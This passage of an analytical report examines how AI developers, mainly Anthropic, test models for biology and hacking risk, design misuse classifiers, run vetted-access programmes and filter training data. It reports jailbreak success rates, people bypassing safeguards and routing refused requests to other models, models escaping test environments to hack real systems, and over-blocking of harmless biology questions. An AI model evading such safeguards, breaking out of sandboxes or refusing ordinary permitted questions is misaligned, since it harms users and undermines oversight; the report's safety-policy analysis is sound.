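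The two accounts place the conference in different cities, Santa Clara and Santa Cruz. The 10 days and the "almost a week" are probably compatible, since one figure is the delay and the other is the time spent on the work. A bigger limitation is that both accounts relied heavily on Anthropic's people. Booth, in *Behind my first TIME cover*, wrote that he spent three days at the company's headquarters and did nearly a dozen interviews with executives and researchers, and thanked an Anthropic employee for "deep access". Bloomberg Businessweek reported no scores from the trial and didn't explain which later result reassured the team. Outsiders know that Anthropic delayed the model, but they can't judge whether the company was right to release it afterwards.

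The episode is good evidence that specialists inside a company can get a finding to the person who decides. The chief executive gave up the release date within days of an unwelcome result, and he turned down a faster option his staff had offered.

The episode is weaker evidence for the benefits of early testing because the alarming result came so close to the release. Anthropic employed the specialists and controlled the checkpoints, but still learned of the possible danger at about the time an outside tester might have reported it. The work that followed led to a new assessment of the model, with no reported change to its training or safeguards. The Gryphon experts also contributed without being employees, since they needed only a model to test and to be included in the work.

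### Claude Opus 4

Three months later, Anthropic faced a similar question and could not settle it by more testing. Its policy at the time sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on biological laboratory safety levels. As Bloomberg Businessweek explained the levels, a Level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but nothing reliably useful or more detailed than a search engine could provide. A Level 3 model could significantly help somebody with basic technical knowledge make or use one. If a model reached Level 3, Anthropic had to add protections against theft and users who trick the model into giving dangerous information. Until these were ready, it had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or withhold it.

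Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists biology tests that included trials of how much the models helped people plan to acquire a weapon, probing by experts, long virology tasks, virology questions with images, and shorter computational biology tasks. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave Level 3 help. It released Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 with Level 2 safeguards.

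Opus 4 came out on 22 May 2025. Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME that in internal tests it had advised novices better than earlier models had, and called the launch the first real test of Anthropic's pledge to hold back certain models until it had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists make bioweapons.

Anthropic hadn't shown that Opus 4 was dangerous, but it added stronger safeguards because its tests couldn't show that the model was safe enough without them. If its policy had required proof of danger first, the model could have been released with the old safeguards. Requiring evidence of safety makes sense when missing safeguards would do much more harm than unnecessary ones. If unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit of harm, counting both money and blocked harmless questions, and missing safeguards do 100,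 it's worth adding them once the chance that they are needed rises above about 1%. Few tests in biology could lower the estimated chance below that.

The approach works only if the safeguards are ready when the uncertain result arrives. Three days before the launch, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Anthropic expected to reach Level 3 soon, perhaps imminently, and had already begun to strengthen its protections. That preparation may be the best example of how early testing helps a company. Without it, the same uncertain result would have forced Anthropic to hold back or weaken its new model. The February scare may have sped up the work, though Bloomberg Businessweek didn't connect the two.

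In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models, such as Opus 4, were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. Anthropic had aimed its 2025 safeguards mostly at novices who might try to recreate known weapons, so this assessment doesn't show that the safeguards were an overreaction. The company said it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models.

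More tests don't necessarily remove this sort of uncertainty. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the next biological threshold, but wrote that the case for this was less clear than it would like, partly because restrictions on information limited its understanding of who might attempt an attack and what abilities they would need. Staff can run a test ten times in a testing window and still not know how the score relates to a real attacker. Somebody who has seen intelligence reports on potential attackers might add more to the assessment than running the test ten more times.

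### When a finding doesn't lead to a safeguard

In-house specialists can find a danger, help build a safeguard against it and still leave a gap. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The company disclosed this in August 2026 and downgraded a verdict it had given in February.

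This lapse was less serious than leaving the classifiers off for customers would have been, because contractors are a smaller worry than anonymous members of the public. But it complicates the argument for faster testing. Anthropic already had biologists, classifiers and a testing process that could stop a release within days, and the gap still lasted most of a year. Testing what a model can do more quickly won't show whether the company applies its protections everywhere people use the model, and responsibility for checking that can easily fall between teams.

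Companies can also learn of a danger and release the model anyway. Anthropic made both of its 2025 decisions under a policy that it rewrote in February 2026. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, the company reasoned that withholding its own models makes the world little safer if other companies are releasing dangerous ones. Anthropic promised to keep to its original commitments if it had a substantial lead over its rivals. Kaplan argued that it was better for the world if the company stayed at the frontier, where it could do safety research and press for regulation. The effect of a worrying biology result now depends more than it did in 2025 on what the leadership thinks at the time and how far ahead the company is.

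Even so, Anthropic announced larger delays later that year. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

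The finding seems to have come in time to affect the decision, but outsiders can check only part of this account. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical reading of Amodei's essay by Tech Trenches, points out that the six-week delay applied to the start of training for Anthropic's next model, which the company moved from November to January, and not to the release of a finished one. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date. The critic accepts that some delay probably occurred, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic had released new versions of two of its models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

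The hold on releases is easier to check than the change to the training date because customers can see whether a model has appeared, though they can't tell when it would have appeared without the hold. The critic also notes a longer and less publicised hold. According to Amodei, Anthropic kept back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. If so, the company was willing to act on concerns about a model even when that meant losing ground, but it is hard to separate the benefit of employing specialists from the influence of a chief executive who was willing to wait.

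### How much time outsiders get

The outside experts in Anthropic's 2023 biology project had six months, while the investigation that the Gryphon experts joined in February 2025 lasted almost a week. But the Gryphon experts' timing was more useful, because the company had not yet released the model and was waiting for an answer.

By 2026 Anthropic was using several outside testers for a single model. The system card for Opus 4.6 lists the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; Apollo Research and Andon Labs, which test how models behave; and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tested the model's biology capabilities against the higher threshold and assessed its hacking ability. Anthropic used such third-party work as evidence when it decided which safeguards the model needed, and it consulted outside experts on the final results. Anthropic's account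 of the decision sets no minimum period for any of this outside work.

The number of days testers had is only a partial guide to how good the testing was. A tester who has a helpful-only checkpoint for a week may learn more about a model's biology than one who spends a month with the public version. Computing time matters too, particularly in hacking, where a model may need many hours for one attempt. And a tester who leaves after reporting a problem can't say whether the company fixed it. For each outside test, a reader would want to know how many days the testers had, which checkpoint they used, whether it refused requests, and whether they could test again after a change. Anthropic helpfully states in the Opus 4.6 card that results refer to the final version unless otherwise noted, but by the time that version is tested, changing the training is hardest.

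Delays also affect outsiders more. If training in the earlier calculation overruns by 10 days and the company keeps its release date, staff drop from 10 rounds to 5, which would still deal with most of the problems they know how to look for. Outsiders drop from 2 rounds to 1, so they can report a fault but can't test the repair.

A longer fixed wait would narrow this gap. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Safety and security work is exempt from the wait, according to Tech Trenches, so testers could use the time. On the invented figures, 14 days would allow 1 outside round or 7 inside ones. Amodei also wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which would allow 6 to 9 outside rounds. If each round removes a third of the remaining problems, between 3% and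 9% would be left, which isn't much worse than the share left after 10 inside rounds in 20 days. Neither wait would necessarily delay a release to customers, so a company could still sell a model before outsiders had finished testing it.

### Access without employment

In this example, most of the benefit of inside testing comes from having access rather than from being an employee. Suppose that the outsiders' 10 days consist of 3 days arranging access, 2 days learning how the system works, 2 days testing and 3 days writing a report and getting it cleared. The testing alone takes as long as a whole inside round. If the outsiders already had accounts, knew the system and could talk directly to the engineers, they might need 3 days in total, and they could finish 6 rounds in the 20-day window. By the earlier assumption, that would leave 9% of the problems, compared with 44% after the outsiders'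 original 2 rounds and 2% after the insiders' 10.

Johnson reported that Anthropic had embedded evaluators from METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do), SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, with "employee-like access" to its models. If these evaluators can test the same checkpoints at the same time as staff, speed gives a company little reason to prefer staff. The arrangement is too new to show whether embedded evaluators work as fast as staff.

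Employment probably keeps some advantages. Staff can ask an engineer to change a training run and expect the request to compete with other internal work, while an embedded evaluator may be able to do no more than recommend. Staff may also learn about planned models before anyone outside does, and can start writing tests for them. And companies can end an outsider's access whenever they like, in which case the next round doesn't happen. (They can dismiss an employee too, but losing a specialist costs them more.)

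Outsiders who work with several developers can try a test that revealed something at one company on another company's models, if their agreements allow it. In the calculation with blind spots, 10 rounds of testing by the same people missed 21% of the problems, nearly all of a kind the team had never thought of. One round by people who had seen different models could find some of these.

Who should pay the specialists therefore depends less on speed than on who can get the model changed and on the risk that an employer will influence the specialists' judgment.

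### Fixing the test instead of the risk

Repeated testing seems to improve the tests, because staff who have seen many models' results learn which tests have become too easy. By February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its hacking tests. On one of them, Cybench, the model solved nearly every problem when given 30 attempts at each. "Saturated" overstates its result on the other headline test, CyberGym, where it scored 66% with one attempt at each problem. But in their own testing, Anthropic's staff had also seen signs of abilities that these tests didn't capture, including some they had expected to appear only later. They concluded that they needed harder tests, which they would have had less reason to do from the old scores alone.

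The same example shows the limit of this benefit. Anthropic had a permanent cyber team and had run the tests on model after model, but models improved faster than the staff could write new tests. The existing tests stopped being useful for tracking progress before Anthropic had replacements that could do so.

A team that works quickly can also start to improve its results without improving the model. If a change to a model's safeguards that has no real effect still has a 10% chance of passing the test by luck, the chance that at least one such change passes is 19% with 2 attempts and 65% with 10. A team that can run more rounds is therefore more likely to end up with a safeguard that passes the test but doesn't work. This can happen without anyone cheating. Engineers who see which questions the model got wrong will naturally fix those first, and the model may learn to refuse a particular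 wording while still answering the same request in other words.

More attempts to elicit a capability can only raise a model's best score, so Anthropic's habit of counting the highest scores pushes its assessment towards caution. But if the team re-examines only the alarming results, it becomes more likely to clear a dangerous model. Suppose that a test raises the alarm on a dangerous model 80% of the time. If the company believes the first result, it wrongly clears the model 20% of the time. If it repeats the test after every alarm and believes the second result, it wrongly clears the model 36% of the time (the original 20%, plus a fifth of the other 80%). In February 2025 Anthropic re-examined an alarming result and then cleared the model. More rigorous tests are a good reason to overturn an alarm, and Amodei asked for them, but a reader who can't see the tests can't rule out that repetition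 alone changed the result.

Working fast also makes mistakes harder to notice. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that tested Opus 4.6 and to analyse the results. It found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals, and didn't think that using it this way had created a significant risk. But it warned that teams working to short deadlines might accept code changes they don't fully understand. A biologist who gets test results two days sooner because a model repaired the software has to rely on that repair being correct.

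The tests can also cause harm. Johnson noted that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped from internal testing environments, and that some had hacked into real systems. Each extra round of testing with a capable checkpoint is another opportunity for this, particularly when the testers have removed its refusals. That's a reason to make the testing environment more secure before adding rounds.

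The usual way to avoid fitting a safeguard to its test is to hold back some of the questions. Staff use one set during the fast rounds and don't look at the other until the end. In the example with ineffective changes, this cuts the chance of a lucky pass from 65% to about 6.5%, because a change that passed the first test by luck has only a 10% chance of passing the second. This works better if someone other than the engineers holds the second set, because once a team fails the final test and adjusts the model, the questions are no longer unseen. An internal review team could hold them, or an outside institute, which would need only a short period with the final model and could report a pass or fail without showing the company the questions.

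## Deciding which biology and security questions a model may answer

A safeguard can pass all its tests and still stop the wrong requests if the people who decided what it should stop chose badly. In-house biologists, chemists and security researchers make many of these decisions. They have to turn their judgment into a rule that a machine can apply within moments to millions of questions from strangers.

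The machine is usually a classifier. It can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative).

### From expert judgment to a trained classifier

Experts begin by writing down, in ordinary language, which requests are dangerous and which only sound dangerous. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. If one category covers requests for help making a virus spread more easily, the model should still tell a schoolchild why flu spreads in winter and a nurse how long a patient stays infectious. The exceptions take a lot of work because the experts have to think of all the ordinary people who use the same words as a dangerous person.

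A classifier needs far more training examples than a few biologists could write, so engineers have a language model generate harmful and harmless requests from the rules and vary their wording, style and language. The experts' time is best spent on pairs of requests that look alike, where one is harmful and the other harmless. Engineers train the classifier on the labelled examples, then test it on new requests of both kinds. When it makes a mistake, the experts may find that the label was wrong or that the rule was unclear.

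Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested this method in *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025. They used 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get past a model's safeguards. Adding classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took about 24% more computing. A skilled person might succeed more often than the machine-written jailbreaks did, but the paper at least reports both kinds of error, jailbreaks that get through and ordinary requests that are refused.

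The company also sets the threshold for how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false positives but more false negatives, so any company can quickly reduce complaints by accepting more risk. Better rules and examples can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. An outsider who hears only that false positives have fallen can't tell whether the company improved its rules and examples or raised the threshold.

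Anthropic designed its hacking classifiers to block more than harmful requests, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They also block ambiguous requests, which clearly concern security but could be defensive, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign. Someone who finds a minor jailbreak will often get answers only to requests in this margin, where the answers are very unlikely to do harm.

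### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and deliberately blocked it from answering almost all biology questions. It released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. When a classifier blocks a biology question, a less capable Anthropic model, which the company calls a fallback, answers instead. The fallback was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and Claude Opus 5 by August.

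Anthropic explained its reasons in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It had found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biology tasks and could give an attacker help unavailable elsewhere. It also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the launch for everyone by weeks or months. Biologists weren't clearly worse off than if Anthropic had waited, since they could still use the Opus models, but they gained much less from the launch than programmers did.

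Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The average can be that low even if one group of users finds the model nearly useless. For example, if 4% of sessions involve biology and the classifier stops all of them, the average is 4%, but a biology teacher gets a fallback every time.

An unsigned test from soon after the launch, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, suggests that something like this happened. The tester ran Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark, 15 in each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked 43, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

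| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The tester used Anthropic's coding tool, where a block produced an error message instead of a fallback. Such an error can halt a longer automated job.

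Nobody appears to have repeated the test, and its author is unknown. The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. The tester also emphasized that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions on each, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The safer conclusion is that the classifier blocked a lot of harmless life sciences coursework and none in the unrelated subjects, which fits Anthropic's stated aim.

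Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution, describing harmless uses in detail so that the classifier would allow them. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, wrote new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result. On 7 August it announced that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its testing. People could now ask Fable 5 about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Anthropic said the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

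Anthropic described the same figure differently in September, writing in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August wording covers every biology fallback, including those of professional researchers, whom the September wording leaves out. If the September wording is the accurate one, a virologist may have noticed very little change.

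Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if it didn't intend the block. It intends to block dual-use research, so a vaccine scientist's harmless question that gets a fallback doesn't count. Under the ordinary meaning of the term, that scientist is among the people false positives hurt most.

### Why rare misuse makes the line hard to draw

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The experts then improve the rules and cut the false flags by 85%, while the classifier still catches the same 95.

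| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 19,998 | 3,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1 in 212 | 1 in 33 |
| Time to review every flag, at five minutes each | 1,674 hours | 258 hours |

Nearly all the flags from both classifiers are wrong, even though the classifiers seem accurate, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Even after the improvement, a company that banned everyone it flagged would ban 32 innocent people for each guilty one, assuming each request came from a different person. Rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model would be more sensible than banning the users. One analyst would need about 209 working days to review every flag before the improvement, and about 32 after it.

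Anthropic's 7 August announcement gave no false-negative rate for the old classifier or the new one. It said the new one would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The false-negative rate can't be worked out from the 85% reduction. In the example, total flags fall by 84.6% if the new classifier still catches 95 harmful requests and by 84.8% if it catches only 60, so nobody could use the number of fallbacks to tell which case applied.

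Reading ordinary traffic wouldn't reveal the misses either. The 5 missed requests are among about 980,000 that the classifier let through, so an analyst would have to read nearly 200,000 to expect to find one. The company has to rely on testing the classifier with harmful requests that its experts invent. If they write 200 and the classifier catches 190, its true catch rate for requests of that kind is probably between 91% and 97%. The test doesn't measure how well the classifier catches dangers that the experts didn't think of.

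Anthropic presumably has such figures from its checks. It might reasonably keep a breakdown by topic secret, since that would show an attacker where to look for gaps. A single overall rate would reveal much less, and the company has published one before, for its 2025 experiment.

A miss rate of 5% is more reassuring than it sounds if someone needs many answers to do harm. If the misses were independent, three harmful requests in a row would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting past the classifier. They aren't fully independent, because a trick that works on one request may work on the next, so companies worry most about a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards across a whole class of requests.

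### Vaccines, snake venom and a grant application

Better categories can't settle every case, because a harmful request and a useful one are sometimes identical. Anthropic gives two examples. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A rule strict enough to stop a poisoner would probably have stopped the early work on captopril too. Fable 5's rules still cover toxicology, so they would probably send a scientist doing similar work today to Opus 5.

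Anthropic faced a similar problem in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the application, which concerned chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months. The researchers proposed altering the virus in ways that would affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. This kind of research could help people design vaccines or make the virus more dangerous.

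The purpose was unclear from the text alone. Anthropic's investigators became more concerned because the application suggested the researchers were civilians but placed the work at a military research institute. They found that the request would normally have gone through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve.

The classifier had worked as intended, but the project continued. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude later gave editorial help with the project's research materials, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. One company's classifier has limited effect against a determined group that can use more permissive models from other companies.

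In a second case, the block probably made more difference. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that these gave mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis. The company was judging its own safeguards, but the estimate is plausible given how limited those models were.

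Opus 5 gave more help with research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. Somebody using a reseller's account had it draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifier didn't intervene because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, but knowing which genes disable the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to strengthen it. When Fable 5's classifiers block a biology question, Opus 5 answers instead, so the fallback only protects against what Opus 5 can't or won't do.

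Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. The biology classifier hardly interfered because Anthropic had aimed it at novices seeking known weapons. The company banned these researchers for using Claude from regions it doesn't serve, which is much easier to establish than what somebody intends to do with a toxin.

Anthropic didn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Scripps News reported that the company had found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days but could not be certain whether they were legitimate. Readers can't calculate a rate without knowing how many ordinary biology projects used Claude in the same month. NDTV's *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans* noted some scepticism about the findings.

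Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that people rarely ask a model outright for a bioweapon (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). The danger comes from many small pieces of specialised help, which a classifier that judges each request separately is poorly suited to detecting. Anthropic concluded that in highly technical dual-use work a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

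### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

The security rules depend more on what a user asks the model to do than on the subject. That probably explains why Fable 5 answered all 15 computer-security questions in the unsigned test.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, such as a form that accepts more text than the program has room to store. An exploit is working code that uses the mistake to make the program do what the attacker wants. Once someone finds a vulnerability, the program's owner can fix it, but an attacker still has to write the exploit and may have to combine several against well-protected software. So a model that finds vulnerabilities but won't write exploits gives defenders most of the help they need and attackers much less.

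The distinction between finding a flaw and exploiting it isn't perfect. A skilled attacker may need little help after learning where the flaw is, and defenders sometimes need an exploit to prove that a flaw is real or to persuade a manager to fix it first. But the distinction is more useful than anything available in biology, where people who discover how a virus could become more dangerous can't quickly release a fix.

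Anthropic moved this boundary within three months. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating an exploit. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

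Anthropic said that weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It considered the technique routine defensive work but still trained a new classifier to block it. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

In September Anthropic let everyone use the next version, Fable 5.1, to look for vulnerabilities. The classifiers still send some tasks to the Opus models, including writing exploits, penetration testing (authorised break-ins) and looking for flaws in compiled programs when the user doesn't have the readable source code. Anthropic probably treats these searches differently because people who own a program usually have its source code, though independent researchers and malware analysts often don't.

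Anthropic reported that the security safeguards in its coding tool intervened around 60% less often per session. Elsewhere it described this as blocking 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop came from allowing a use that it had previously meant to block. The safeguards may also have become more accurate, but the figure doesn't show by how much. They were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a model that was better at hacking.

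The safeguards measurably reduce performance on ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding ability, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. When the safeguards intervened on a security task, an Opus model finished it. The safeguards probably lowered the score on that test by about five points.

### Judging the user

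Since a pharmacologist and a poisoner can ask the same question, companies have also begun to consider who is asking. A trusted access programme gives vetted users capabilities that a company withholds from the public. Under its earlier Level 3 safeguards, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after checking by hand that their organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and protected its information.

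The company now runs two larger schemes. Its Cyber Verification Program lets security teams apply for access to more of the models' hacking abilities. Its Life Sciences Verification Program loosens the biology safeguards for professional research and leaves other safeguards in place. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program admits select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, after considering their biosafety and security controls, among other things.

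Vetting uses information that a classifier doesn't have. A company can check whether a laboratory exists, who funds it and whether it has the facilities for the work it describes. Chemists who pass also don't have to justify every question they ask.

The rarity of misuse also affects vetting. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 10 of them intend harm. Vetting rejects 8 of those 10, but also 5% of the honest applicants, or about 500 scientists. The 2 dangerous people it approves then face weaker safeguards than an anonymous member of the public, so the company still has to monitor what vetted users do.

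The September cases also show how vetting could fail. Most of the people Anthropic investigated in biology were working scientists at real institutions, so a check on credentials alone might have passed them. Anthropic pointed to the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Such researchers could answer every question on an application honestly while unknowingly working on a weapon.

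An approved account may also be used by people who were never approved. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers. In a separate hacking case, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A trusted account with looser safeguards would be even more attractive to thieves, which is presumably why Anthropic examines an applicant's information security as well as its purpose.

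Access can also depend on nationality. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, though Anthropic was working with the government to include others. By mid-November, vetted life scientists and security teams could apply for the next version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, they had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. A drug company with unpublished compounds could reasonably object to that. Anthropic is building a system that would keep the data on the customer's own infrastructure instead.

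### What researchers objected to

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash at launch, when AI researchers learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions on biology, chemistry and security. The unsigned test reported that tutoring, coursework and discussion of scientific papers in these subjects had become largely unusable.

Anthropic accepted much of this. It said it had expected the false positives to frustrate legitimate biology users, but went ahead anyway because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The August rewrite largely answered the complaints of students and patients, but not those of professional biologists, to whom the company offered the verification programme instead. At launch, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks. In September it had enrolled only its first participants and expected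 to open applications soon. That was a long wait for anyone whose work depended on access, though Anthropic was probably right not to rush the vetting.

Meanwhile Anthropic's own scientists could use AI abilities that other biologists could not. *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results from the company's Mythos and Opus models and acknowledged that the company still blocked life-science research in its most capable model. In September Anthropic reported that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets attached to them as intended, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. There's a good safety argument for testing a dangerous ability in-house first, but Anthropic also plans to develop drugs, so the restriction may give it a commercial advantage.

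Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Reuters that the company was "always balancing" faster medicine with limits on the risk. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Neither company has published how many legitimate researchers its safeguards turn away. Those figures would show the burden on researchers more clearly than a general admission does.

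Some scientists think that AI companies overstate the biological danger. Outsiders, including biologists who lose access, have trouble checking because the evidence behind the restrictions is mostly internal. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.1, objected that the company had disclosed no independent evaluation of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside testers a similar version of the model to study other dangers.

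### Leaving the knowledge out of training

Classifiers and vetting control who can reach dangerous knowledge but leave it in the model. Developers can also try to keep a model from learning it by removing hazardous documents from the training text. Experts again define what counts as hazardous and label examples, and engineers train a classifier to find such documents. After training the model, they test whether it lacks the dangerous knowledge but has the rest.

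If a filter wrongly removes one page on how cells copy DNA from a model's training data, the model loses little, because thousands of other pages teach the same thing. But the losses can add up in a narrow field. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 2% of a collection of 1,000,000 documents, 50,000 of which are on biology. If nearly all the mistakes are in biology, the model loses about 40% of its biology documents. Harmful documents that the filter misses also matter, since a large model may learn a fact from only a few examples.

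In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some of them on filtered text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. The filter first flagged documents containing telltale terms, and a trained classifier then judged those documents. The models trained on filtered text had much less knowledge of topics used as proxies for biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

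The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering is most useful for models that anyone can download, because whoever runs a copy can leave out the classifier. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the request, for example through a search tool. The finding about unrelated abilities also doesn't show how much usefulness the model would lose for a virologist.

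Anthropic's researchers reported a smaller effect the same month in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Filtering lowered a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin over chance by about a third. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, coding or prose. But the model scored less than nine points above chance even without filtering, so the experiment gives little evidence of how filtering would affect a model that already outscores most virologists.

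Filters can also remove only the relevant tokens from a document instead of the whole document. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing tokens reduced the unwanted ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. The method also worked better as models grew. Their largest filtered model was as bad at medicine as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

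These results make filtering look practical, but they concern medicine, a broad subject that a filter can recognise fairly easily. The knowledge needed to make a weapon is narrower and often overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a vaccine. A filter that removed everything useful for altering viruses would also remove much of what vaccine designers need. Restoring that knowledge would require further training, whereas Anthropic rewrote a classifier in several weeks.

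Filtering also conflicts with trusted access, since a model that never learned virology can't give a vetted virologist more help than it gives the public. Igor Shilov and colleagues tested a possible compromise in *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025). During training, they steered what a small model learned about biology into a separate set of parameters, which they could then delete. When some training documents were mislabeled, this gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge. A company might delete those parameters from the public version of a model and keep them in a version for vetted scientists. The experiment used English Wikipedia, though, and a frontier model learns from vastly more text, much of it harder to label.

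## What offensive-security staff do inside a developer

Much of the work of offensive-security researchers is hands-on because they can test dangerous attacks safely, which biologists usually can't do. They build test environments where a model can attack systems without causing harm, verify the model's reported successes, report the flaws it finds, and advise executives on whether the results justify delaying a release.

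### Setting up a hacking test

Many hacking tests are versions of capture the flag, a game that security professionals play for practice. Someone hides a piece of text (the flag) on a computer, and the player must break in and retrieve it. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40 of these challenges, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). More elaborate tests use a small network belonging to an invented company. A specialist decides what each computer does, which weaknesses to plant, and how strong the defences must be for the result to be informative about real companies.

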